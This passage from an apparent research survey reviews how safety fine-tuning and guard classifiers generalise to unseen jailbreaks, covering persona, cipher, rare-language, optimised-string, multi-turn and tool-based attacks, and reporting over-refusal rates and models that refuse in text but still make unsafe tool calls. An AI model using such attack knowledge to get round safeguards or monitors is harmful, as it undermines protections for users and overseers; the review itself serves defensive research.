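The mixed set was best or joint best on every test. It even beat the set of only past-tense prompts on the past-tense test, although it contained far fewer of them. Its largest advantage was on AdvBench, where the prompts address the model as a particular character ("persona modulation"). It beat the better single-method set there by 27 points, but it was also the only one of the three sets with persona modulation in its training prompts. Its advantage over ReNeLLM alone was smaller on two outside collections of jailbreaks,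 at six points on DAN and five on JailbreakV.

Wu and colleagues added a disguised prompt to TRIDENT-Edge only if it jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B, and describe no such filter for the single-method sets. Some of the mixed set's benefit may therefore come from training on attacks that worked, rather than from variety. The ablation also does not report over-refusal rates, so part of the difference could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

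The results are not specific to one model, but they again depend on the test. On Gemma-7B, fine-tuning on TRIDENT-Edge reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on the persona-modulation test to 31%, compared with 71% for WildJailbreak. On JailbreakV, the two datasets gave nearly the same ASR, 24% and 26%.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found a similar benefit from adding attack methods. It trains a model to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. One version learned from 63,000 WildJailbreak examples, and the full version also learned from jailbreaks made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. The full version was more resistant to TAP and ReNeLLM, two methods absent from its training. However, it also had more examples, and TAP closely resembles PAIR, since both use a language model to write and revise attacks. The same study found that as few as 500 examples made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct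 robust to several attacks, which suggests that quantity matters less when training teaches a general procedure.

### The case for quantity

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Egida. They used four models that their developers had already trained to refuse: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Each model generated the unsafe answers used as the rejected ones in its DPO pairs, so each had its own dataset of between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

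To compare quantity with variety, they drew training sets of increasing size from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles, and did the same with 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics. The twelfth style is probably the undisguised request, since their training split lists only 11 disguises. They tested every model on the held-out topics and styles.

More data made all four models safer. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving at a steady rate. After training on all the data, the attack success rate (ASR) on the held-out material had fallen by 10 to 30 percentage points. Greater variety sometimes lowered ASR, but not significantly, and quantity had a stronger effect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend thousands of examples and describe variety as helpful but "not fundamental".

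The held-out styles were not equally new. ReNeLLM variants appear in both the training and test sets. Seven of the nine test styles come from FuzzLLM, so the average ASR depends heavily on how well the models resist that one generator. A training set could improve a model's resistance to many other kinds of attack without changing the average much.

The effect of adding examples in this study may also come partly from longer training. The smaller models trained on batches of eight pairs, so one pass through 2,000 pairs gave only 250 updates. The updates were also small, because the learning rate was 200 times lower than the one *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used for SFT. The two methods use different losses, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Repeating 500 pairs four times would have shown whether the models needed new examples or just more updates.

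More data can also make a model refuse too often. The researchers supplemented Egida with prompts from other sources and trained Llama-3.1-8B on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, the model refused up to 35% of harmless prompts that look toxic, and up to 70% of a harder subset. The larger Qwen model showed no such rise, so the effect of more data on refusals varies between models.

Every mixture of Egida with ordinary, harmless preference pairs produced a less safe model than Egida alone, and the researchers advise against mixing them. In WildJailbreak's results, by contrast, harmless examples made the model more resistant to DAN. Those examples look like jailbreaks, so the model can learn from them where harm begins. Ordinary preference pairs contain little information about that boundary and may simply have pulled the models towards being helpful.

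In DPO, the rejected answers can also be varied. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled harmful answers from a model in three ways and trained it to prefer refusals over those answers. The jailbreak success rate fell from 75% before this training to 36% with answers from ordinary independent sampling, 41% with those from a second method, and 24% with those from the paper's own method, which searches for answers that differ from one another. The paper's method may also find more harmful answers, so quantity could account for part of this gain.

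### More kinds of failure for guard models

Feng and colleagues tested whether training guard models on several kinds of failure helps them recognise an unfamiliar one. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has seven test sets. One contains jailbreaks, and the others contain different failures, such as extreme flattery of the user, lies about a failed software tool or insecure code. The basic training set has 85,164 labelled conversations and deliberately excludes all seven.

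For each of the seven kinds of failure, the researchers trained one guard on the basic set plus the other six kinds. They also trained six separate guards, each on the basic set plus one of those six, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. This "union" measures how much the individual datasets help by being similar to the held-out one. If the guard trained on all six caught more than the union, then training on varied failures together taught it something that training on them separately did not.

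Their appendix gives the shares of jailbreak conversations caught, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations in the familiar test set:

| Model used to build the guard | Basic training | Six other failures added | Union of six guards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 44.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 49.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
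| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

Adding the other failures improved jailbreak detection by 11 to 31 percentage points in five of the six models and made no difference in the sixth. Only the largest Qwen guard beat the union, so by the researchers' standard there is little evidence that variety itself helped with jailbreaks.

That standard may be too strict. Each of the six guards in the union can raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they might flag as many as 6%. Allowing more false alarms makes it easier to catch real failures. With the basic Gemma 2 9B guard, raising the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 2% increased average detection across the seven tests from 38.8% to 44.1%. A fairer comparison would limit the union's combined false alarm rate to 1%.

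Scheming, in which a model's reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan, gave a clearer result. The single guard beat the union in all six models, and with Gemma 2 9B it caught 81.6% of cases, compared with 58.4% for the union and 37.1% after basic training. By contrast, the same model caught no insecure code after basic training and only 1.9% after training on the other six failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to deal with unforeseen failures.

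The number of examples also varied here. For the jailbreak test, the six other failures gave the single guard 9,652 extra conversations, while each guard in the union had between 1,006 and 2,203 extra. The single guard therefore had more examples as well as more variety, but it usually did no better than the union.

### Do the results conflict?

The four main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

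| Study | Starting model | Training | What varied | Was quantity held fixed? | Distance from training to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Base model | SFT | Types of prompt | In one series | New prompts from known tactics; DAN |
| Wu and colleagues | No safety training | SFT | Wording, topics, six attack methods | Yes, in the main comparison | Some methods in training, others outside it |
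| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Already trained to refuse | DPO | 1–12 styles, 1–6 topics | Varied alongside variety | Held-out styles and topics, with some related variants |
| Feng and colleagues | Pretrained model | Guard classifier | Kinds of failure | No | Different kinds of failure |

The starting model is probably the most important difference. Llama 2 7B had to learn from WildJailbreak that disguised requests can be harmful. The models in the Egida study had already been through their developers' safety training, which may have included thousands of jailbreaks. For these models, either one or twelve extra styles would be a small addition to data that may already be varied. The Egida result is therefore good evidence about adding safety training to a finished model, but poor evidence about designing safety data from the beginning.

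Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained each model only on prompts that had made it fail, so even a set with a single style of attack targeted that model's weaknesses. A developer who collects examples without first testing the model may waste many of them on attacks it already resists, so a broad collection is a sensible precaution in that case.

The training method may matter too, but these studies can't isolate its effect. Differently disguised prompts can lead a model to the same harmful answer. DPO, unlike SFT, directly makes that answer less likely, which might protect against disguises that were absent from the training set. If so, variety of prompts would matter less for DPO, but testing this would require training the same starting model on the same prompts with each method.

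How similar the training attacks are to the test attacks explains much of the remaining variation in results. In the TRIDENT ablation, mixing six attack methods gave an advantage of 27 points when the test used one of those methods, and five or six points on outside collections. The Egida tests excluded nearly all the training styles, so an extra style could help only if its benefit carried over to other styles. In MOOD, the extra data contained no jailbreaks. A broader dataset is more likely to include something similar to the next attack, and this benefit is larger and better established than any general resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

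The number of named styles can also be a misleading measure of variety. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, compared jailbreak families by the activity they produce inside a model. They recorded this activity just before the model begins its answer, because the choice between refusing and complying is largely made there, and then found the main directions in which it varies across prompts. Families that look different as text overlapped substantially in this activity. The model learned to resist attacks from fewer training examples when the examples were chosen to cover these internal directions than when they were chosen for varied text.

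If the same is true of Egida's styles, going from one to twelve may have increased variety much less than it increased the number of styles. Several are small variations on a common idea, such as telling the model to avoid certain words or to use only short ones. By contrast, the harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak added no new tactic, but they broke the link between looking like a jailbreak and being harmful, and the DAN rate fell by 28 points.

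On DAN, Wu and colleagues found that training on six methods beat training on one by six to ten points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also held DAN out of training but found no significant benefit from more styles. An effect of that size might be too small to detect in their experiment, or it might disappear in models that have already had safety training. To resolve this disagreement, researchers would need to start from a base model, vary the number of tactics and the number of examples independently, keep the number of updates fixed, and test on attack families absent from all the training sets.

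The evidence so far supports different priorities for base models and finished models. A developer starting from a base model gains most by including some of every type of prompt, including harmless prompts that look harmful, before adding more of any one type. A developer improving a finished model can expect most of the benefit from a few thousand examples of the model's own failures, and should measure over-refusal before adding more.

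## Which unseen attacks does training carry over to?

Training protects best against new attacks that resemble the ones it covered, but attacks can resemble one another in wording, language, format or their effect inside the model. In recent experiments, protection carried over widely between attacks that left the request readable in a language the model knows well. It carried over less reliably to attacks that used rare languages, altered characters or tool calls. There is little direct evidence on whether training on single-turn attacks protects against attacks in long conversations.

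### New wordings and altered characters

The studies of past-tense requests and conditionals found that safety data in one grammatical form protect only partly against others. Research on a related problem, indirect prompt injection, gives a cleaner comparison between new wordings and new encodings. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses among named options, such as whether a customer's message is positive, negative or neutral. The attacker writes part of the text and tries to change the choice. These attacks are not requests for harmful content, and Laya writes no answers, so the experiment doesn't measure refusal. It is still useful because the researchers controlled which attacks entered the training data.

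They fine-tuned several copies of Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 extra ones. For the control model, the extras simply repeated ordinary examples. For the others, the researchers added attacks to those repeats, from one or all of four families: commands to pick an option, leaked labels that name one, character noise such as typos and invisible characters, and irrelevant boilerplate. The held-out sentence attacks used new commands, fake chat formatting and false claims that a reviewer had confirmed the answer. An attack succeeded if it changed an answer that Laya otherwise got right. The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, compared with the control:

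| Attacks added to training | New sentence attacks (control: 34.3%) | New Unicode tricks (control: 34.7%) | New boilerplate (control: 17.0%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commands | −30.0 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Leaked labels | −29.1 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Character noise | −4.5 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Boilerplate | −15.8 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| All four | −30.0 | −3.0 | −7.4 |

In the paper's main comparison, which uses a slightly different set of items, training on all four families reduced the success rate of held-out sentence attacks from 33.4% to 3.4%. The combined success rate of Unicode and boilerplate attacks fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

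Training on commands alone protected against new sentences as well as training on all four families did. Khan and P conclude that the model learned to resist any sentence that names an option, whatever its template. Training on the boilerplate, which contained no instruction, still removed almost half of the successful sentence attacks, so part of what the model learned may simply have been to ignore irrelevant text at either end of a message.

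Even training on character noise barely weakened Unicode tricks. The more tokens an edit added to the text, the more correct answers Laya lost (a rank correlation of about 0.96), which suggests that these edits do damage by making the text unreadable rather than by persuading the model of anything. On another version of Laya, a filter that turned odd characters back into normal ones cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5% without retraining. The filter's designers knew which tricks would be used, so that figure is a best case.

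Each family had only about five templates, and the researchers trained each model only once. Repeating the training of one earlier version changed its scores by 1.1 points on average, so the 30-point falls are reliable, but differences of a point or two mean little. The low average success rates also understate the risk from repeated attempts. Against the model trained on all four families, a typical held-out string succeeded 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 of them on each item and keep the best succeeded 58% of the time.

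### Encoded requests

When a model refuses harmful requests written in ciphers, it is hard to tell whether it recognizes the harm or refuses all text in ciphers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure over-refusal on ordinary text and encode only harmful content.

Blanket refusal is a realistic possibility. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested models that accept images and found that Claude Sonnet refused 69.44% of safe inputs. It suggests that models over-refuse most on inputs of a kind that is common in safety data but rare in the rest of training, as ciphers probably are. A model could then learn to treat the cipher itself as the sign of harm, as the "cue only" rule does in the toy model.

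*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) compared how well models decode harmful and harmless text in four simple ciphers, such as Morse code. Claude decoded about 71% of the harmless texts exactly but only 46% of the harmful instructions, so its response depended at least partly on the content. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only six percentage points. Neither developer discloses how many ciphers its safety data contained, so the difference could come from transfer or from direct training on ciphers.

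### Optimised strings and human-written attacks

Obidov, Yu and colleagues found in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) that training on optimised strings can protect against human-written jailbreaks, and vice versa, even though the two look nothing alike. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and scales the outputs of some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Training picks 20% of the heads and learns a rule for each that sets the scaling factor, between 0.2 and 5, based on the prompt.

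The researchers applied the method to five open models, using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They trained separate versions on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and strings from GCG, a standard optimisation method. They then tested each version on nine kinds of attack, with 235 new prompts of each kind. The table gives the share of prompts rejected, in per cent, averaged over the five models (higher is safer):

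| Harmful examples in training | Plain requests | Human-written | GCG strings | PAIR (written by a language model) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (undefended) | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 |
| Plain requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| GCG strings | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 |

Across all nine kinds, the models trained only on plain requests rejected 96.4% of prompts, and those trained on an equal mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings rejected 96.6%. Their over-refusal rates were also almost the same (10.3% and 10.1%), so on this evidence, coverage of attack types hardly matters.

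That conclusion depends heavily on the starting models and the test. The undefended models already rejected about 71% of the prompts, so they had learned a good deal about refusing before the experiment. Six of the nine kinds of attack use optimised strings, which usually leave the request in plain English. None of the nine relies on a cipher, another language or a long conversation.

The method may also transfer differently from ordinary fine-tuning. Rescaling a head can make its signal stronger or weaker, but can't change what the signal represents. If a model already computes something that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a few plain examples may be enough to identify which signals to strengthen. Those signals could also help against disguised requests. The training answers also favour strengthening existing signals, because Obidov and colleagues modelled them on refusals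 that each model already gave. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter billions of weights, so it has many more ways to fit 15 examples, including shortcuts that fail on a new disguise.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* found much weaker transfer from plain requests, but it used ordinary fine-tuning and started from a base model. Either difference could explain the gap.

Obidov and colleagues compared their method with SFT on the mixed data, but the SFT models were too badly damaged for the comparison to be conclusive. They rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary prompts, and four of the five fell to about chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gentler fine-tuning might have produced different results on unseen attacks.

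Training on plain requests helped less against adaptive attacks. When the attacker could revise prompts against the trained models, the share of PAIR attacks they rejected fell from 93.8% to 81.5%, and the share for GCG fell from 95.6% to 88.9%.

### Common and rare languages

English safety data can protect other languages surprisingly well. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled by editing the models' weights. They then used DPO to teach refusal again, with preference pairs in different sets of languages. The six "high-resource" languages, which have plentiful training text, were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The six "low-resource" ones were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Average ASR, in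 per cent, was as follows:

| Training languages | Preference pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven, without English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

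Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The results for the 70B model support this, especially in Slovenian, where attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. But for the 8B model, attacks in the low-resource languages succeeded less often after English-only training than after training in all twelve. The multilingual training sets also contain up to 12 times as many pairs as the English-only set, so the 70B model's gains may come partly from having more data.

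The researchers avoided that problem in another series by training the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. English training reduced the success rate of Latvian attacks from 53.9% to 6.2%, slightly below the 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training reduced the success rate of English attacks only from 74.7% to 35.0%. Training on one language often helped against attacks in related languages. After Czech training, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time in Polish but 18.8% in Latvian.

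There are two reasons to be cautious about the English results. First, after English-only training, the 8B model answered in the language of the question much less often; the rate fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe but may be useless to the person asking. Second, Meta had already safety-trained both models. Disabling refusal may have left much of the effect of that training intact, in which case brief training in English could have restored old behaviour in many languages rather than created it.

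Training carries over less reliably to unseen languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained models only on high-resource languages and tested them on others. On a translated version of AdvBench, the attack success rate was 1.16% for Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% for Qwen3-8B. On MultiJail, a collection of multilingual jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in English can still answer most of them in the rarest languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) sent translated harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include every answer that wasn't a refusal, so some of the Bashkir and Tajik answers may have been confused rather than dangerous.

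### Single messages and conversations

Attacks spread over several turns often succeed where single messages fail, but part of the advantage comes from having more chances. In *AutoAdv* (2025), attacks succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time over five. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, so this result alone is not evidence of a weakness specific to multi-turn conversations.

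*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns, because it compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, with one attempt at each. Success rose with the number of turns. However, a different system wrote the single-turn prompts, so the attacks may also have differed in quality. Both studies tested finished models rather than training one on single-turn data to see how far the protection carried over.

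*MUSE* (2025) fine-tuned models on multi-turn data alone, and every kind of single-turn attack it tested became less successful. On Llama3-8B, the success rate of attacks in other languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5%. This training may carry over because multi-turn conversations contain many of the same harmful requests and disguises as single messages. Training on single messages is less likely to protect against multi-turn attacks, because single messages contain no examples of a gradual change of subject.

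### Chat and tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has access to tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools such as a bank transfer function. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required approval or requested protected data.

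Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat. Command-R 7B had the lowest rate, but only because it seldom used tools. It made calls for just 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, and this difference in wording may explain some of the gap between chat and tool use.

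The effect also appears in models that accept images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), access to tools raised the average rate of failed refusals from 40.7% to 47.7% in open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% in proprietary ones. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the safest model when none had tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

These studies measure how finished models behave. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, also tested whether training carries over. They gave models a tool for fetching web pages and recorded whether each model used it for a harmful task. In about a third of the harmful calls, the model refused in writing but fetched the page anyway.

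The researchers then fine-tuned models to refuse the same tasks in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. This reduced but did not eliminate harmful calls in three combinations of model and training recipe that still used the tool normally for harmless requests. Training on text refusals can therefore also change how a model uses tools. The evidence is limited because each combination had only one training run and the tool could only read pages. Fewer harmful calls also don't guarantee safer answers. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful tasks but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of all harmful tasks, mostly using information from its earlier training.

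### One refusal signal, or several?

A leading explanation for broad transfer is that many attacks suppress the same signal inside the model. While reading a prompt, a model represents it at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging the activations for many harmful prompts, doing the same for harmless prompts, and subtracting:

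$$
r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{r \cdot h(x)}{\lVert r\rVert}
$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $z(x)$ measures how far $h(x)$ points in the refusal direction. In the simplest account, the model refuses when $z(x)$ is high, and a jailbreak works by lowering $z(x)$.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested this account on three models with four kinds of attack: GCG strings, PAIR, a genetic algorithm and human-written templates. All four moved activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. When they reran the successful attacks with $z(x)$ held at its average value for the undisguised requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

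If the account is right, training that strengthens this signal, or teaches the model to refuse without it, should help against every attack that suppresses the signal. That would explain why 15 plain requests were enough for Obidov and colleagues. It would also explain some failures, since a stronger signal helps little if the model never recognises the harm, as may happen in Tajik, or if the signal has little effect on tool calls. Some developers now train directly against suppression of the signal.

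The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that raising the signal can restore refusal, but it doesn't rule out that attacks also work in ways other than suppressing the signal, because a strong enough push towards refusal may override them. Gupta and colleagues found that adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts as well.

Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single switch. Removing the direction made three of the five models refuse fewer harmful requests, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The signal was weaker with tools available in four of the models. In all five, a weak signal helped to predict unsafe calls, and when one unsafe and one safe run were picked at random, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. Yet restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, usually by stopping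 the model from using tools at all. Nawal and colleagues also pushed activations along a text-refusal direction, which changed tool use in four of seven models, but not always in the same way.

Transfer also varies by language. Ivanova added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations, which reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian but still left it at 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%). The activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped much more in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. The model seems to have distinguished the two kinds of prompt less well in those languages, so strengthening the refusal signal could solve only part of the problem.

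In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov and colleagues replaced the defense's prompt-dependent factors with fixed ones, so that every prompt got the same adjustment. The average rejection rate fell from 96.6% to 82.9%. One might expect such a drop if different attacks disturb refusal in somewhat different ways.

### Does internal similarity predict transfer?

Outward similarity is easier to measure, but it can be a poor guide. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each prompt with 13,811 known English attacks. A separate language model turns every prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the detector flags prompts whose numbers are close to those of a known attack. With false alarms limited to about 1%, it caught 79% to 88% of translated attacks in a test set full of stock patterns. It caught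 only 3% to 6% in the most varied test set, where English prompts were no easier to catch than translated ones, so the variety of the prompts hurt detection more than the change of language did.

The evidence that training carries over to attacks a model represents similarly is promising but mostly indirect. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined 20 open models and found that a jailbreak written for one was more likely to work on another if the two represented prompts similarly. This result is about an attack transferring between models, not about whether training a model against one attack protects it from another. The closest evidence on training is still Kang and colleagues' finding that examples chosen to cover a model's internal directions improved resistance more efficiently than examples chosen for varied text.

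Comparing the internal refusal signals of two languages at a single layer can also miss a connection between them. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the refusal directions, the Tajik direction was nearly unrelated to the English one, yet removing it raised compliance with harmful English requests from 5% to 33%. The Tajik signal matched the English one better at earlier layers, and the Bashkir signal matched it better at later ones.

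Surface similarity between attacks predicted transfer well in *Antares-Smaug*, where training on one kind of inserted sentence protected against other inserted sentences but did little against altered characters. For disguises that leave a request readable, however, the results of Obidov and colleagues favour similarity inside the model as the explanation, because gibberish strings and human-written jailbreaks have little in common on the surface. Researchers could settle the question by training on each of many attack families, testing against all of them, and checking which kind of similarity, measured before training, better predicts the result for each pair.

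## Do the answers and the training method matter as much as the prompts?

Two datasets with identical prompts can train a model to behave differently, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The model can lower the loss by learning any feature that distinguishes the two answers, even one unrelated to harm.

Suppose that GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer in polished prose, and that the model in training wrote every rejected answer in a rougher style. The model can then rank every pair correctly just by learning to favour polished prose. DPO scales each update by the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. If style alone raises $\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]$ from 0 to 5, this probability drops from 0.5 to about 0.007, which makes the update about 75 times smaller. The pairs then provide little training signal about what makes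 the preferred answers safe.

### Answers from the model itself or from others

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the answers. They gave six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, half of it on safety data, then trained them with DPO on answer pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. In three versions of the pairs, the source of an answer determined its label, and the model's own answer was always the rejected one. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst from a pool of answers. The last version used the dataset's original human-ranked pairs.

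The test used 100 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column uses a cruder measure, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase. All figures are percentages:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | ASR, Llama-3.1 8B | ASR, Mistral 7B v0.3 | ASR, Qwen2.5 7B | ASR, mean of six models | No refusal phrase, mean of six |
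|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-preferred | Model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 | 86 |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 | 77 |
| Best from six models | Worst from six models | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 | 63 |
| Human-preferred | Human-rejected | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 | 74 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 | 36 |
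| Best of model's own | Worst of model's own | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 | 54 |

Pairs made only from a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for all six models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts, the source of the answers made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the effect seems specific to safety.

The spread from 14% to 57%, with the same prompts throughout, is as large as many of the effects of varying the prompts. It probably reflects ordinary refusal more than resistance to jailbreaks, because AdvBench's requests are undisguised, although Wang, Chen and colleagues call it a jailbreak test. The ranking also depends on the measure. The pool of eleven models produced the most explicit refusals, while models trained on their own answers more often replied without refusing but gave less harmful content.

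### Did the models learn surface differences?

Wang, Chen and colleagues think that the models trained on mixed sources learned to recognise style instead of safety. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it fell gradually with the model's own answers. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap. Across the datasets, ASR was lowest when the answers in each pair were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Training on pairs that were very hard to separate led to a higher ASR, perhaps because their answers hardly differed in safety.

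The researchers couldn't identify the surface feature. In one setting with human-preferred answers, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average length of the answers, 60% when they removed odd formatting, and 53% when they matched how relevant the answers were.

Mislabelled pairs could explain part of the result. Two of the versions differ only in their rejected answers. ASR averaged 26% when those answers came from the dataset and 57% when they came from the model itself. The models had already been through safety SFT, so some of their own answers were probably refusals, which this method still labelled as rejected. Many of the human-preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are harmful. Pairing one of them with a rejected refusal trains a model to prefer the harmful answer, and matching the answers' length or format would not correct this.

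The versions in which a reward model judged both answers are therefore a fairer comparison. In those versions, training on the model's own answers led to an average ASR of 14%, compared with 22% and 28% for the two mixed pools. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also paired outside answers with the model's own, but only where the model's own answer was unsafe, and their training reduced attack success. Using answers from other models seems safe if somebody checks which answer in each pair is safer.

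### When a DPO stage makes models easier to attack

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters with plain harmful requests and 11 kinds of jailbreak. Some developers had released both an SFT-only version of a model and a version with an added DPO stage. In most cases the SFT-only version was more robust, typically by 10 to 40 percentage points on a given attack. The results include three pairs whose names show the difference:

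| Model | Plain requests, SFT only | Plain requests, with DPO | Mean of all 12 tests, SFT only | Mean of all 12 tests, with DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

The mean attack success rate rose by 7 to 19 points, less than on the worst individual attacks, and some attacks succeeded less often with DPO. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded on 44.3% of requests to the SFT-only version of H2O-Danube2 and 32.9% with DPO.

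The DPO versions often refused at first and then complied. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too little safety material, so DPO weakened the tendency to refuse that the models had learned during SFT. If so, a gap in one training stage's data can undo safety behavior learned in an earlier stage.

The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the researchers compared finished models without changing their preference data. They also acknowledge that models in the same family can differ in ways that developers don't disclose. Testing the explanation would require running DPO twice from the same SFT model, once with safety pairs and once without.

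Models trained to imitate a larger model's answers provide some indirect support. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and had a mean ASR of 28.9%. Two models of the same size, trained on answers that included explicit reasoning about safety, had means of 6.7% and 1.6%. All three learned by imitation, so the content of the answers is more likely than the training method to explain the difference, although other details of their training may also differ.

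### When preference-trained models are harder to attack

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found a large gap in the opposite direction. They attacked 13 open models with GCG, the standard method for optimising attack strings, searching for up to 24 hours per string. They measured how much each string raised the success rate on 25 harmful requests. Developers had trained six of the models for safety with preference optimisation (DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback).

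Strings developed on other models had almost no effect on these six. Even strings developed on Llama 2 13B itself raised its ASR by only four points on average. After 100 steps of direct search, the ASR of several models aligned only by SFT had risen by at least 40 points, while that of Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, both preference-trained, had not risen.

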